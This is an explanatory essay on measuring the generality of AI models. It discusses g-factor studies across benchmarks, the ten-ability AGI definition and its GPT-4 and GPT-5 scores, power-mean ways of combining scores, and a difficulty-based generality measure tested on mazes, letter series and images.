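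Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, well above the human figure, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. They suggest several reasons for the difference. Models don't get tired, so their tests can have hundreds or thousands of questions and measure performance very precisely. None of the tests was spatial, whereas a broad set of human tests would include some spatial ones. But even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

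These two studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the models in them were far weaker than today's. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to newer benchmarks and finds that the first component captures about half the variance. All its main weights are positive, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the rest. A second, much smaller component separates models that were good at operating computers and other multi-step tasks from models that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. The title calls this component "Claudiness", and a colleague of the author's recognized the pattern as Claude's.

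Two studies from 2026 found an even stronger common factor. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. For the 19 models with complete results on five of the benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

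| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by a general factor |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About 50% by the first component |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by the first component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by a single factor |

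The percentages are not directly comparable because some come from principal components and others from factor analysis, and because they depend on the number of tests. With five unrelated tests, the first component would explain at least 20% of the variance, but with 39 it might explain only a few percent. *ADELE technical blog*, from researchers who work on AI evaluation, partly attributes the conflict between the early results to the choice of tests. Factor analysis can find the structure of a set of abilities only if the tests cover those abilities, and psychologists needed decades to assemble such tests for people.

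The choice of models is also a problem. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. Many of the models were slightly retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few originals, so treating them as independent overstates how much evidence they provide. Ilić and Gignac removed 85% of their initial 3,862 models for this reason, but got much the same results from larger samples with more near-copies. Hardy and colleagues allowed for the copies in their statistical analysis and also found a strong general factor.

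### An ability, or size and effort

A strong common factor among models may come mostly from comparing small, old models with large, new ones. Testing children of different ages together has a similar effect. Suppose each pair of ten tests correlates at 0.3 among children of the same age. If we test children of many ages, and age adds as much variance to each test as everything else combined, the correlations rise to 1.3/2, or 0.65. The first component then accounts for 68.5% of the variance instead of 37%, even though the correlations among children of the same age are still 0.3.

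For AI models, the equivalent of age is release date. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks but warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures. Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025 will outscore GPT-2 XL from 2019 on almost any test. Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing the differences from that line. The average correlation among these differences was 0.71, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance.

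Release date is therefore only part of the explanation. But Krakauer's correction doesn't remove differences in size or training effort between models of the same age. For example, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku came out together in March 2024, Opus as the premium model and Haiku as the small, cheap one. If Opus beats Haiku on every test, that still strengthens the common factor after the correction.

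Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. He proposes a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect the scores. This statistical model fitted the data better by measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. Hardy and colleagues likewise found that the general factor rose very reliably with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a language model. After they accounted for the general factor, the separate factor for instruction-following depended on how developers had tuned a language model and hardly at all on its size.

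Model size can't be the whole explanation either. Ilić and Gignac found that parameter count accounted for only about 25% of the variance in the general factor, with the largest gains among small models. Parameter count doesn't measure the amount or quality of the training text, so training effort as a whole may explain considerably more.

Even if size and effort fully explained the common factor, it could still reflect a real ability, just as strength is real even though it depends on muscle size. That depends on whether the extra resources improve one ability that helps with everything or many abilities separately, possibilities Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a developer who improves the underlying ability improves performance on every task. In the contingent case, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each because customers want all of them. Similarly,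 expensive hotels tend to have both better beds and better soup than cheap ones, even though improving the soup doesn't improve the beds.

Both cases produce positive correlations, so the common factor alone can't distinguish them. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as a little evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, and the models were from 2024 and 2025.

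Epoch AI suggests a better test, which is to check whether an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for correlates with the others. The neuropsychological study came close to this by giving ten models adapted versions of three psychological tests, which covered pattern reasoning, spatial memory and switching between rules. The models' overall results on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average score on 11 ordinary benchmarks, which favours the deep case. But results on the picture version of the pattern test correlated at only 0.09 with the same average. Ten models is also a very small sample, and since the original tests are decades old, the models' training data may include a good deal about them.

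Researchers also dispute whether models' scores reflect intelligence or achievement. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) defines intelligence as the maximum capacity to achieve new goals, and argues that current evidence shows achievement or expertise instead. Equal marks mean different things if one student has memorised the answers to last year's exams and another has never seen the material. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best models scored near zero on its unfamiliar games, which fitted this argument. By November several models had reached near-perfect scores, which fits it less well. The factor analyses can't settle the dispute, because a common factor would look the same whether the tests measured achievements or abilities.

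### A population of copies

The main limit of the g factor as a measure of generality is that it describes a population and does not measure how general any member of it is, as Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) point out in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*.

If a thousand identical copies of a person who can cook, do accounts, write songs and repair engines took ten tests, they would all get the same scores. Everyone's distance from the average would be zero, so the formula for the correlation between tests would give zero divided by zero. The population would have no g factor, even though each copy could still do everything the original could. In practice, luck would make the copies' scores differ slightly, but luck on one test is unrelated to luck on another, so the correlations would be about zero and the first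 component would explain only about 10% of the variance.

A strong common factor can also appear when the things tested have only narrow abilities. If a thousand pocket calculators, some with dying batteries, were tested on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, those with good batteries would do well on all four tests and the rest would do badly on all four. The scores would have a very strong common factor, although no calculator can do anything except arithmetic.

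An individual's score on the factor doesn't measure breadth either. In the table of five people, Ben scored 4, 4 and 6, for a total of 14. Someone who scored 7, 7 and 0 would have the same total and the same place on the first component, but couldn't do one of the tests at all. In this example the factor score is close to an average of a person's capability, which doesn't show how evenly that capability is spread.

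Gignac and Szodorai propose treating AGI as the variance that AI systems' performances have in common. This has the advantage of separating generality from human-level performance. Psychologists find a g factor among people of low ability as well as high, so there is no reason why "general" should mean "as good as a human". But on this definition, whether a machine shows general intelligence depends on which other machines exist. If only one AI system existed, the definition could not be applied to it, however versatile it was, because correlating test scores requires more than one system.

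The same difficulty affects Krakauer's argument that a claim to be approaching AGI should be a claim about how the correlations between benchmarks change over time. The first component explained 92% of the variance on five benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released in the following six months. He concludes that AI is moving away from a single general ability and towards greater diversity. Each figure comes from only seven models, and he could not confirm statistically that a second factor had appeared. Even if the fall is real, it shows that the models' strengths became less alike, and each of the later models could still be more general than the earlier ones. If every model got full marks on all five benchmarks, the correlations would vanish.

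Changing the population can also change the factor. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into an index that ranks models on a single scale of general capability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an attempt to put people on the same scale. This is difficult because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single order of difficulty suits both.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argues that what separates humans from chimpanzees hardly varies from one person to another. Nearly every human brain has whatever lets people learn law or calculus, which no chimpanzee can learn.

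The g factor doesn't reflect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. If we add 100 points to every score in the table of five people, each average rises by 100, nobody's distance from the average changes, and the correlations all stay at 0.5. A study of human differences could therefore describe g perfectly and still leave out most of what makes humans general. If we gave the same tests to a mixed group of people and chimpanzees, a very large common factor would appear, and it would mostly reflect the difference between the two species.

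## Ability profiles and how to combine them

An ability profile lists one agent's scores on several broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and vision. It shows where the agent's gaps are, and it can be made without a population of test-takers, which the g factor requires. To get one measure of generality from a profile, a tester has to combine the scores, and different ways of combining them can give very different totals for the same system.

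### Ten abilities at 10% each

The best-known profile of AI models comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025), which defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. Versatility corresponds roughly to generality, and proficiency to capability.

To work out what an adult's versatility consists of, they turned to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which combines work by the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It rests on more than a century of factor analysis of mental tests, and most major intelligence tests now follow it. It puts g at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture quickly, at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the middle level into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the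 total:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
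| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person you met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
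| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability's ten points cover several narrower skills. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth four points, deduction two, working out what other people believe two, planning one, and adapting to feedback one. GPT-5 got half the points for induction, none for adapting to feedback, and full marks for the rest, for a total of seven.

The definition describes tasks but doesn't supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a model with the best tests available at the time, so a developer can't simply train for a published exam. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the drawback that two graders may reach different totals for the same model.

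"A Definition of AGI" deliberately leaves job skills out of its score. A system could therefore get full marks and still be unable to work as a paralegal, like a well-educated adult who has never studied law. In the paper's terms, the score concerns human-level AI rather than economy-level AI, and it doesn't directly predict automation. The paper reserves the term "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost everything better and more cheaply than people, including physical work. It also rejects profit as a sign of generality, since the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

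This definition avoids the role test's demand that one agent fill everyone's job, but it may not avoid the composite human standard. A total of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree requires. Burnell and colleagues cite the definition as an example of existing measures that lack robust comparisons with people. Without such a comparison, we don't know what an actual well-educated adult would score, or how many would reach 90%.

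### The missing scores for 2026

The totals of 27% and 57% are for older models. In August 2026, the web page that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there appears to be no published total for any 2026 model. Researchers still use the old table. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published in November 2026, takes its ability scores from it.

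Some of the entries must be out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues count the ARC puzzles as a test of on-the-spot reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of almost every game in ARC-AGI-3. It would probably score higher on this ability than GPT-5, which got seven points, but a new score for one ability isn't enough to update the total.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an AI Frontiers article about the framework by people who worked on it, describes GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. This refers to its total score of 57%, which doesn't measure how much effort remains. The missing points may be harder to gain than the earlier ones were. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total rose by 30 points, while the score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero.

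### Which abilities belong on the list

Taking the list of abilities from an existing theory is useful because, as Aguilera Briones points out, the list was fixed in advance. A developer can't pick the four abilities its model is good at and call them general intelligence. But Aguilera Briones also notes that although the theory is older than the dispute about AGI, the decisions about how to adapt the tests to machines and weight the results came later.

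Those decisions can change a system's total score substantially. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, McGrew's version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. If a tester restored those six with the same weight as the others and GPT-5 scored zero on each, its total would fall from 57% to 36%.

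Other researchers start from the same theory but choose different abilities or weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) leaves memory and speed out of its generality score because it measures them elsewhere. Without speed and the three memory abilities, GPT-5's total would rise to 77%. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) gives half the weight to sensory and motor abilities, so a system that scored zero on those could not exceed 50%.

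Burnell and colleagues also have ten items, but theirs include attention, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). They measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and the network. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed toward the total, so a faster chip could raise a model's total even if the model couldn't do anything new.

Like the g factor, the theory comes from studying how people differ, so it may miss abilities that everyone shares. Machines may also have abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues give the example of perceiving a scene with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and say that later versions of their list will have to include such abilities.

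### The power mean

Even testers who agree on the abilities can disagree about how to combine them. Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten scores, which is the same as taking their ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. Ten extra points in mathematics then make up exactly for ten missing points in memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this rewards specialists and hides severe gaps. He proposes using the power mean, a family of averages that includes the ordinary one:

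*Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)*

Here *s₁* to *sₙ* are the scores on *n* abilities, and the exponent *p* controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the scores' product. When *p* is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

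Suppose one system scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another, while a second system scores 50% on both:

| Exponent | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 30% | 50% |
| −1 | 18% | 50% |
| No lower limit | 10% | 50% |

Choosing an exponent means deciding how much balance across abilities should count toward generality. With an exponent of 1, the two systems count as equally general, and with an exponent of 0, the second counts as clearly more general.

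For GPT-5, the ten scores as fractions of full marks are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. With an exponent of 1, they add up to 5.7, and dividing by 10 gives 57%. With an exponent of 0.5, their square roots add up to about 7.005, and dividing by 10 and then squaring gives 49%. The geometric mean is zero because the memory storage score is zero and the scores are multiplied together.

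Fourati gives slightly different figures, with an arithmetic mean of 58% and a result of 50% at an exponent of 0.5. These would be the results if one ability were ten points higher. AI Safety Newsletter's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms* also gave 58% for GPT-5, so he may have used an earlier version of the scores.

His table shows 16%, rather than zero, for the geometric mean because he replaces every zero with one millionth of full marks to keep the calculation from breaking down. The choice of replacement adds no information about GPT-5's memory, but it strongly affects the result. For the published profile, a floor of one millionth gives 15%, one thousandth gives 31%, and one billionth gives 8%.

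To avoid picking one exponent, Fourati averages the score over all exponents from −1 to 1. This average is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. Without the floor, GPT-5's published profile gives about 22%.

Averaging over a range of exponents still requires judgement, since somebody has to choose the range. Half of Fourati's range consists of negative exponents, at which a single true zero reduces the result to zero. He considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and matches GPT-5 on everything else. The arithmetic mean would rise by only three points, to 60%, but the area-based score would more than double, to about 54%.

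Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with other tests. GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, which is closer to the 24% from his measure than to 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on a set of hard reasoning problems, close to the 7% from his measure. This is weak evidence, because we have no particular reason to expect percentages from different tests to match. A benchmark's designers can make its scores as low as they like by choosing harder questions.

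Strict combining rules are also very sensitive to how abilities are divided. McGrew's list treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability. GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10 on storage and 4 out of 10 on retrieval. If a tester merged them into one ability with a score of 20%, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 61%, but the geometric mean would rise from zero to 54%, with no change to the model.

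Dividing the abilities more finely has the opposite effect. GPT-5 scored zero on keeping a rhythm and on musical judgement, two parts of auditory processing. Either zero alone would make its geometric mean across all narrow skills zero, and a tone-deaf professor would get the same result.

### Whether a severe gap should cancel other strengths

Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree with Fourati. They warn that their total could mislead, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with it. In their example, a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. That system's area-based score would be about 36% without a floor, and its geometric mean would be zero.

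Suppose a woman has the same profile after a brain injury. She reasons, reads and calculates as well as any educated adult, and remembers what she learned before the injury, but she can't retain anything new for more than a few minutes. A score of zero is absurd, because she can still follow an argument, translate a letter and do the crossword. But 90% seems too high if it suggests that she can do nine tenths of what other people do. She couldn't follow a court case from one day to the next or learn her new neighbours' names.

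How much the gap matters depends on how many abilities a task needs at once. Suppose that each task needs a certain number of the ten abilities, that every combination is equally common, and that she fails whenever a task needs the one she lacks. The share of tasks she can do is then easy to work out, and so is the exponent that would give her the same score:

| Abilities each task needs | Tasks she can do | Exponent with the same result |
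|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.30 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 or below |

The arithmetic mean is right if every task uses just one ability, and the geometric mean is right if every task uses all ten. Neither assumption is realistic. Hendrycks and colleagues note that complex tasks rarely use only one ability. Advanced mathematics needs reasoning as well as mathematical knowledge, and understanding a film needs hearing, vision and working memory. If a typical task uses two or three abilities, her score should be between 70% and 80%.

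Choosing the exponent this way makes it partly a question of fact, which researchers could study by recording which abilities real tasks need. Burnell and colleagues say that such work is still needed, and that researchers have much to learn about how the faculties they describe relate to real-world performance. The answer will also depend on the mixture of tasks. Memory storage matters far more in a job, where much of the work depends on what happened in previous weeks, than in a half-hour exam.

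A single number may not even describe the gap. Burnell and colleagues note that a person can be able to learn skills through practice but not be able to learn facts, so the woman might get better at a new craft without remembering any of her lessons. The test of memory storage includes learning a sequence of steps as well as recalling names and stories, so a score of zero would mean she could do none of these.

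### Filling the gap with a tool

The woman could keep a notebook and look up the name of the man she met yesterday when someone asks for it. In a sense, her skill in reading and writing would then make up for her poor memory, which skill in calculus could not do. Adding up scores does not distinguish between these two cases.

AI developers use similar workarounds. One is to give a model an enormous context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, so that it can reread everything instead of remembering it. Another is to let it search a database when its recall is unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues call these methods "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality. Long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and don't scale to work that takes days or weeks. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that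 keeps adjusting its weights as the model gains experience.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing whole systems, so they would judge the result and ignore the mechanism. On this view, a database counts as a memory if it works as well as one.

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on support of this kind, from software that preserved its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize found that on games Astra could solve with or without preserved reasoning, preserving it made Astra about 3.7 times as fast and nearly halved the text it processed. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the model loses its earlier observations if the oldest text is cut off when the context window fills up. Compressing the history, rather than cutting it, helped GPT-5.6 Sol keep what it had learned about each game.

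In another ARC Prize experiment, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze-like game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to deal with combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. That is a good reason not to compare the scores directly with people's. But a person who builds a ladder to reach a shelf has solved the problem, and Astra likewise deserves credit for making its tools.

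The notebook has limits, though. Suppose a client has told the woman never to phone him at work. The note helps only if she thinks to check it before she calls, and she doesn't remember that there is anything to check. She could read the whole notebook every morning if it had ten pages, but not if it had ten thousand. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same objection to long context windows, and their tests include applying a person's preferences over time without a reminder.

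A tester can settle this by asking for the information after a day, a month and a year, with and without a reminder, and with much more to remember each time. If a system passes, there seems to be little reason to lower its score because of what its memory is made of. If it passes only the one-day test, the tool has filled a small part of the gap, and the score for memory storage should be low but not zero.

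### The case against any single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that general intelligence has no single correct score for a combining rule to produce. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and as more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Since the possible goals and environments are vast in number, general intelligence has a vast number of dimensions, and nobody has a non-arbitrary way to list them and weigh them against one another.

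Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a researcher who divides cognition into types of task, weights each type and combines a system's results into one number. The researcher might also give a low total to any system with a serious weakness, much as Fourati does. They argue that if this Model X gives the system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. GPT-5's totals of 36%, 57% and 77% illustrate this fairly well, since they come from the same test results and differ only in the choice of abilities.

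In their view, using people as the standard doesn't solve the problem, because humans do well only in a small range of environments. Most of our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Faulting a language model for failing in a desert without power would be like faulting people for echolocating worse than dolphins. They accept, however, that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure.

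Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence familiar and AI's strange, meaning that AI combines strengths and weaknesses in patterns we don't expect. An image classifier may identify thousands of objects correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They reject the critics' claim that such errors prove the classifier understands nothing. People fall for optical illusions, they reply, which would look just as ridiculous to a being immune to them, and nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence. Successes call for the same caution, because a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that tend to go with such a score in people.

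One odd failure can't disprove general intelligence, but it can still be informative. If a child knows that 7 × 8 is 56 but has no idea what 8 × 7 is, she has probably memorised the answer, and her other correct answers may have been memorised too. An error that shows how a system got its correct answers can therefore matter more than the single mark lost. Whether it does depends on how the system handles related questions in further tests.

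### Useful without being unique

The best reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel is that a score can be useful even if other scores would be equally reasonable. Decathlon officials use points tables to combine a javelin throw with a 1,500-metre run, and other tables would sometimes produce a different winner. But an athlete who does better than a rival in all ten events will beat that rival under any sensible table.

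GPT-5 and GPT-4 are in this position, because GPT-5 scored higher on seven of the ten abilities and the same on the other three. No choice of weights or of exponent in the power mean can put GPT-4 ahead. If testers may give each ability any weight between 5% and 20%, GPT-5's arithmetic total ranges from 41% to 76%, and GPT-4's from 14% to 43%. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore depends heavily on the weights, but it leads by at least 15 points when both models are scored with the same weights from this range.

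Whether a current model ranks above a person does depend on the weights, so a tester needs a reason for choosing them. A company that wants a research assistant might give most of the weight to reading and reasoning, while one that wants a night porter might care more about vision and memory.

A total score can be useful even if intelligence isn't a single thing. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, distinguish realists, who think intelligence is one universal capacity, from pluralists, who think it consists of many capacities that no common measure can capture. Strict pluralists reject any ranking of different kinds of system. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligence, the word no longer distinguishes anything. A tester can avoid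 both positions by treating the total as an index made for a purpose, like the points in a decathlon.

The purpose of a score needs to be stated. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that a score can justify one conclusion and not another, and that an average can erase differences that a later decision depends on. He cites companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of made-up information because of how they had built them. A later study found that the tools made things up in more than 17% of queries. Likewise, GPT-5's score of 57% is decent evidence that it was broader than GPT-4, but a law firm can't use it to find out whether a model will remember its clients.

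The profile doesn't show differences between models that both get full marks for an ability. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics in 2025, based on problems that went up to calculus. A newer model that proves theorems nobody has proved before would get the same score.

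## Breadth at each level of difficulty

A profile's total depends on how the tester divides up the abilities. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure of generality that needs no list of abilities. The tester ranks tasks by difficulty, and an agent is fully general if it solves every task up to some level, however low, and none above it.

This gives "general" a meaning that a finite agent can satisfy. No agent can solve every task, but a modest one might solve all the easy ones. Easy tasks also take fewer resources. If situations are equally common and equally rewarding, an animal that copes with two easy ones will usually do better than an animal that copes with one hard one. Limited resources can therefore be a reason to be general at a low level of difficulty, as well as a reason to specialise, which is how Goldfeder and colleagues treated them.

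One of the paper's examples shows why difficulty matters. Two agents each answer 24 questions, in six tests of four, and both get 15 right. On the new measure, the second agent is more general because it did well on the easy questions and badly on the hard ones, while the first missed questions at every level of difficulty, including every question from one field. If difficulty is ignored, the first agent looks more general, because it has similar scores on all six tests and the second scores zero on two of them.

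### The curve and its formulas

An agent characteristic curve plots an agent's success rate, *ψ(h)*, against difficulty, *h*. Everything else comes from the shape of this curve, with the integrals running over all difficulties from zero upwards:

| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | *Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh* | The area under the curve |
| First moment | *M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh* | The same area, with each part weighted by its difficulty |
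| Spread | *S = √(2M − Ψ²)* | How far the curve is from a single sharp drop |
| Generality | *Γ = 1/S* | The reciprocal of the spread |

If an agent solves every task up to difficulty *Ψ* and none beyond, its first moment is *Ψ²/2*, so its spread is zero. Any other agent with the same capability gets more of that capability from harder tasks, which raises the first moment and the spread.

Suppose three agents take a test with difficulties from 0 to 10:

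| Agent | Capability | First moment | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
| Solves half the tasks at every level | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Solves only the tasks above 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

If the test has equally many tasks at each level, all three agents score 50%, so an ordinary average can't tell them apart.

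The last column puts generality on a scale from −1 to 1. On a test with a maximum difficulty of *q*, an agent whose success doesn't depend on difficulty has a squared spread of *C = Ψ(q − Ψ)*, which is 25 here. The largest possible squared spread is twice that. The paper defines normalised spread as

*s = √((S² − C) / (2C − C))*

and normalised generality as *−s*. For the first agent, this requires the square root of (0 − 25)/25, or −1, which isn't a real number. The formula as printed therefore can't produce the range from −1 to 1 that the paper gives. A version that does is

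*γ = ±√(|C − S²| / C)*

with a plus sign when the squared spread is below *C* and a minus sign when it is above. Leaving out the root altogether would also give 1, 0 and −1 for these three agents, but it changes the scores in between. An agent whose success rate falls steadily from 100% at difficulty 0 to nothing at 10 has a spread of 2.9. It scores 0.82 with the root and 0.67 without.

Spread is simple to interpret when an agent has a fixed limit for each kind of task, always succeeding below it and always failing above it. If each level of difficulty has equally many tasks of each kind, capability is the average of the limits and spread is their standard deviation. Someone who can cook up to difficulty 2, do plumbing up to 5 and keep accounts up to 8 has a capability of 5 and a spread of 2.4. Spread then shows how even someone's abilities are, as a profile is meant to, even if the tester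 doesn't know which tasks are cooking and which are plumbing.

The same curve can have different causes, though. An agent that solves half the tasks at every level may have mastered half the subjects, or it may be guessing on yes-or-no questions. To find out which, a tester would have to look for a pattern in the failures or repeat the tasks.

Capability can grow without any loss of generality. *I.G.* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), the report that introduced the measure, gives two curves of the same shape, one about four units further along the difficulty scale. Their capabilities are 10.5 and 14.5, but both have a spread of 0.25.

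A system that solves no tasks has zero capability and zero spread. Since generality is one divided by spread, its generality is one divided by zero, the same as a perfect generalist's. A generality score is therefore not much use without the capability score.

### The simple work of every role

Suppose the hardest tasks that three agents can handle in each of five lines of work are as follows, on a scale from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented:

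| | Office temp | Surgeon | Surgical program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Law | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Aviation | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Electrical work | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Accounting | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **Capability** | 2 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| **Spread** | 0 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| **Normalised generality** | 1 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| **Fields at level 8 or above** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The temp can order the surgeon's gloves, file the lawyer's letters and copy a fuel figure onto the pilot's form. She is fully general, although she can't replace any of the experts. In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues similarly described large language models as reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks.

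If an expert's role requires tasks up to level 8, the temp ranks last on a role test. To fill all five roles, an agent would need a limit of at least 8 in every field, which requires both high capability and a small spread. The temp and the program both fail the test, the temp because she isn't capable enough and the program because it isn't general enough. The surgeon also fails, despite being fairly general at a lower level, so she can be generally intelligent and still unable to take over arbitrary roles.

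The measure also helps explain when one agent can replace another. If two agents are both fully general, the more capable one can do everything the other can. This doesn't follow when they aren't fully general. For example, a surgeon can have a higher capability than a pilot and be unable to land a plane.

A specialist can have a positive score, so zero does not separate specialists from generalists. The surgical program can work in only one field out of five, but it scores 0.35 because its success rate drops from 20% to zero after level 9. If it could do surgery up to level 10, it would solve 20% of the tasks at every level and score exactly zero. An agent scores below zero only if it does better on hard tasks than on easy ones.

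### Mazes, letters and distorted pictures

In the 2021 paper's first test, 496 people each tried 23 mazes. Each maze was a lattice dotted with yellow points, and the aim was to find a route that collected as many as possible. The average normalised generality was 0.31, and about 13% of people scored below zero, meaning that they tended to do worse on the easier mazes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that some of them used a strategy that suits only certain mazes, such as staying near the middle. With so few mazes, a few careless slips might also produce a score below zero.

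A factor analysis of the same results found no substantial general factor, since no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance. Yet some individuals were very general on the new measure, which a factor analysis could not have shown. Here "general" means only that they could solve many different mazes of similar difficulty, so even a perfect score would not show ability at an unrelated task such as spelling.

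The second test compared 48 people with 12 programs at filling in the missing or next letter in a series. The difficulty of a series was based on the length of the shortest program that produces it, with an allowance for that program's running time, and not on anyone's results. People's average normalised generality was 0.45, so this measure of difficulty agreed fairly well with what people find hard.

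Two of the programs looked for regular steps through the alphabet. They were highly capable but less general than most people, because they solved some difficult series that followed such steps and failed simple ones that didn't. A program called MagicHaskeller, which was not designed for letter series, was near the middle of the human range in both capability and generality. Programs that always gave the same letter mostly did badly on both, except the one that always answered "a", which seemed quite general because "a" was the answer to a few easy series.

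Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier image-recognition experiment with people, macaque monkeys and six neural networks. Each subject saw a distorted picture of an object, such as a zebra, for a tenth of a second, then chose which of two clear pictures showed the same object. The amount of distortion determined the difficulty. People were the most capable and the most general, and one of Google's networks came second on both. On the easiest pictures, people and monkeys always had a success score above 0.6, while every network sometimes fell below that.

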